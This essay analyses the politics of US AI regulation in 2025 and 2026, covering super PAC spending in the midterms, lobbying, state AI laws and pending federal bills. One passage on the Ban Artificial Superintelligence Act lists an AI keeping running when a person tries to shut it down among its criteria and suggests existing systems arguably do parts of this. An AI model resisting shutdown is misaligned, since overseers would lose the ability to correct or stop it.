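In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* describes it as modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the method is to build a huge fund, spend it against candidates who want regulation, and reward friends in both parties. The threat of such spending is meant to influence even politicians who are never targeted.

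Public First launched months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave the group's non-profit arm $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, though Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own. The non-profit had other donors and had raised $80 million in total by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

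The table uses figures from a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit soon after the election on 3 November.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Midterm spending | Over $63 million (its own figure) | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), two races uncalled |
| New York's 12th district | $15 million for Bores | $8 million against Bores |

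Spending totals depend on what they include. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays CNBC's count of independent expenditures, mostly advertising, in federal filings to 20 October. By that count, Leading the Future spent about $34 million and groups that favour safeguards spent $39 million. The count leaves out some other money, such as the $3 million that Public First transferred to a committee supporting Wiener. The industry's money could also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes The Intercept's finding that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

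Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of what its money achieved. A group's effect is the number of its candidates who won minus the number who would have won anyway. Suppose that, without help, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning because they were in safe seats, and the other eight had even chances. About 43 would have won without the group's money, two more than the 41 who actually won. These odds are invented, but Leading the Future did favour safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Public First's 59% success rate is no better as evidence of failure, because the group backed candidates in harder races and several Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans.

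Both sides can claim something from the Bores race. Bores lost the June Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, even though nearly twice as much AI money was spent for him as against him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, so the attack may have made him a contender. The industry spent over $8 million to defeat Bores, but Lasher also supports regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause in building data centres.

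Leading the Future's victory still kept an unusually knowledgeable opponent out of Congress, and other candidates will have noticed the risk of opposing the group. But the victory also hurt the group. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after the company's employees objected, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway said in October that he wouldn't give again.

Wiener won his seat in the House. He was already a well-known state senator, and the San Francisco district, long held by Nancy Pelosi, was never likely to elect a Republican. Public First probably made his campaign easier, but there is little reason to think it was decisive. Its support is more likely to have been decisive in North Carolina, where it spent over $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee. Bloomberg says she won her primary narrowly, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler,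 2026), a Politico story, says she "sailed" to victory.

An earlier election had gone badly for advocates. In 2022, a super PAC that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer with a background in AI and pandemic policy, in an Oregon primary. Despite this spending, he lost by a wide margin.

### Did AI change the result?

The industry's largest bet in a competitive general election failed. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Miller and colleagues attribute results like this to a national swing to the Democrats as well as to anger at technology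 companies, so Andrews might have won even without the AI money or her attacks over data centres.

Even safety advocates were cautious about the result. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* points out that voters cited corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration more often than AI, and says it is hard to judge how much catastrophic risk affected anyone's vote. Local votes on data centres were clearer, with people backing restrictions or rejecting developments in 44 of the 45 with complete counts. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, so they aren't a uniform national verdict.

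In this case, the advocates took up the public's concerns. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) summarises a Politico investigation which found that the safety campaign succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about jobs, children and data centres. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle. Allying with people who share these concerns brings votes but risks winning the wrong policy. The Center for AI Safety warns that blocking a data centre in one state mostly moves it to another, and that better algorithms can make models more capable without new data centres.

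The candidates safety donors supported also had aims beyond preventing extinction. Manny Rutinel, who won in Colorado with Public First's help, had worked on a state law that mainly concerns discrimination by automated systems. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community warned of the danger before building a coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. By November the community had a coalition, but most of its members had joined for reasons other than preventing extinction.

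Politicians can also take a donor's money and then side with voters. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he endorsed the kind of state AI rules its funders oppose.

### Industry still has far more lobbyists

Industry had far more lobbyists than groups concerned with extinction, but campaign money was close to even. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. Companies and business associations employed about 85% of them. The other 15%, roughly 500 people, worked for all other clients, including universities and unions, so lobbyists concerned with extinction can only have been a small fraction of the total. In campaign money, advocates of safeguards had a small lead, with $1.15 for every dollar from Leading the Future, according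 to CNBC's election totals.

The lobbying count exaggerates how much of the industry's effort goes into this dispute. A lobbyist for a hospital chain counts if she raised AI once, and most of the others were probably working on copyright, contracts or chips. Companies also want different things. Anthropic, for example, supported California's SB 53. But lobbyists can work on the details of a bill after the public has stopped watching, an advantage that election totals don't capture. They also often need only to block a bill, which can fail in committee or in either chamber, or the president can veto it.

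### What share of AI laws concern catastrophe?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in US states in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's SB 53 is the only one of the 131 laws (0.8%) whose main subject is clearly catastrophic risk. The count dates from November 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Adding that law makes it two of 132, or 1.5%.

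The share among bills introduced is harder to establish, because someone would have to read every bill and decide what it is mainly about. But it can't be large, since even 30 such bills would be under 3% of the total.

More than 98% of state AI laws in 2025 were mainly about something other than catastrophic risk. That is strong evidence that catastrophic risk has not taken over state lawmaking. It is weaker evidence that advocates failed, because two laws may be a good result for a movement this small, and because laws differ in reach. A rule about deepfakes in one state's elections affects few companies, while California's law covers nearly every American company that trains frontier models.

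### Washington by December 2026

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Safety groups had campaigned against the ban, but so had child-protection groups, consumer advocates and state officials from both parties, and with a margin that wide, the vote didn't depend on any one of them. That December, Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

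After the warnings of September 2026, he chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened and the weakest available proposal was adopted, perhaps because it needed no votes and required little of the companies. The administration had been reluctant to show its plans even in August, when it decided not to release its AI framework publicly, according to a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

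Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the strongest proposal of September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Some existing systems arguably do parts of this already, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how the agency interpreted the definition.

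The FRONTIER Act has a more realistic chance of passing. Jay Obernolte, the Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also stop states from imposing their own rules on these subjects. Their earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group thought that draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

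The election strengthened Trahan's position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she was rewriting the bill to let stricter state laws survive and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members, plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because they wanted to protect their own committees' powers.

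None of this was law at the start of December. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would have to win over 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), the former telecoms official Blair Levin said deadlock was likely because Democrats won't pass a bill that broadly overrides state laws and Trump is unlikely to sign one that leaves them in place.

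A compromise could even undo safety advocates' main victories. One panellist in the same discussion thought Congress might agree to override only state laws on safety testing. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, who opposes broad federal control, would still let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. California's and New York's frontier laws are therefore among the easiest state laws to give up in a compromise, unless Trahan's version prevails.

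### When a few people are enough

Political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on technical issues that voters ignore, because expertise and access matter most on such issues. The AI safety community used the same conditions in 2023. UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak could create an institute with a handful of advisers and no vote, and few voters had a view on it. A small group of experts probably has the most influence when a minister has money to spend and a question that nobody has answered yet.

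Advocates had a harder time in California, but their role there is easier to trace because the drafts are public. It seems unlikely that the legislature would have written rules in 2024 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if nobody had suggested the idea. Low public interest let a small group propose the bill, but it also let a few companies and Governor Newsom stop the strict version. Newsom could veto it with little political risk because few Californians would have based their vote on it.

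By autumn 2026 AI policy had become a prominent public issue, which weakened every group that relied on access to policymakers. The industry lost some of its power to frighten candidates, and safety advocates could no longer control what the public worried about. The advocates' draft bills still matter because members of Congress who want to respond to voters need a bill to sponsor. But those members may find it easier to vote for limits on data centres, which their constituents have asked for, than for audits of unreleased models.
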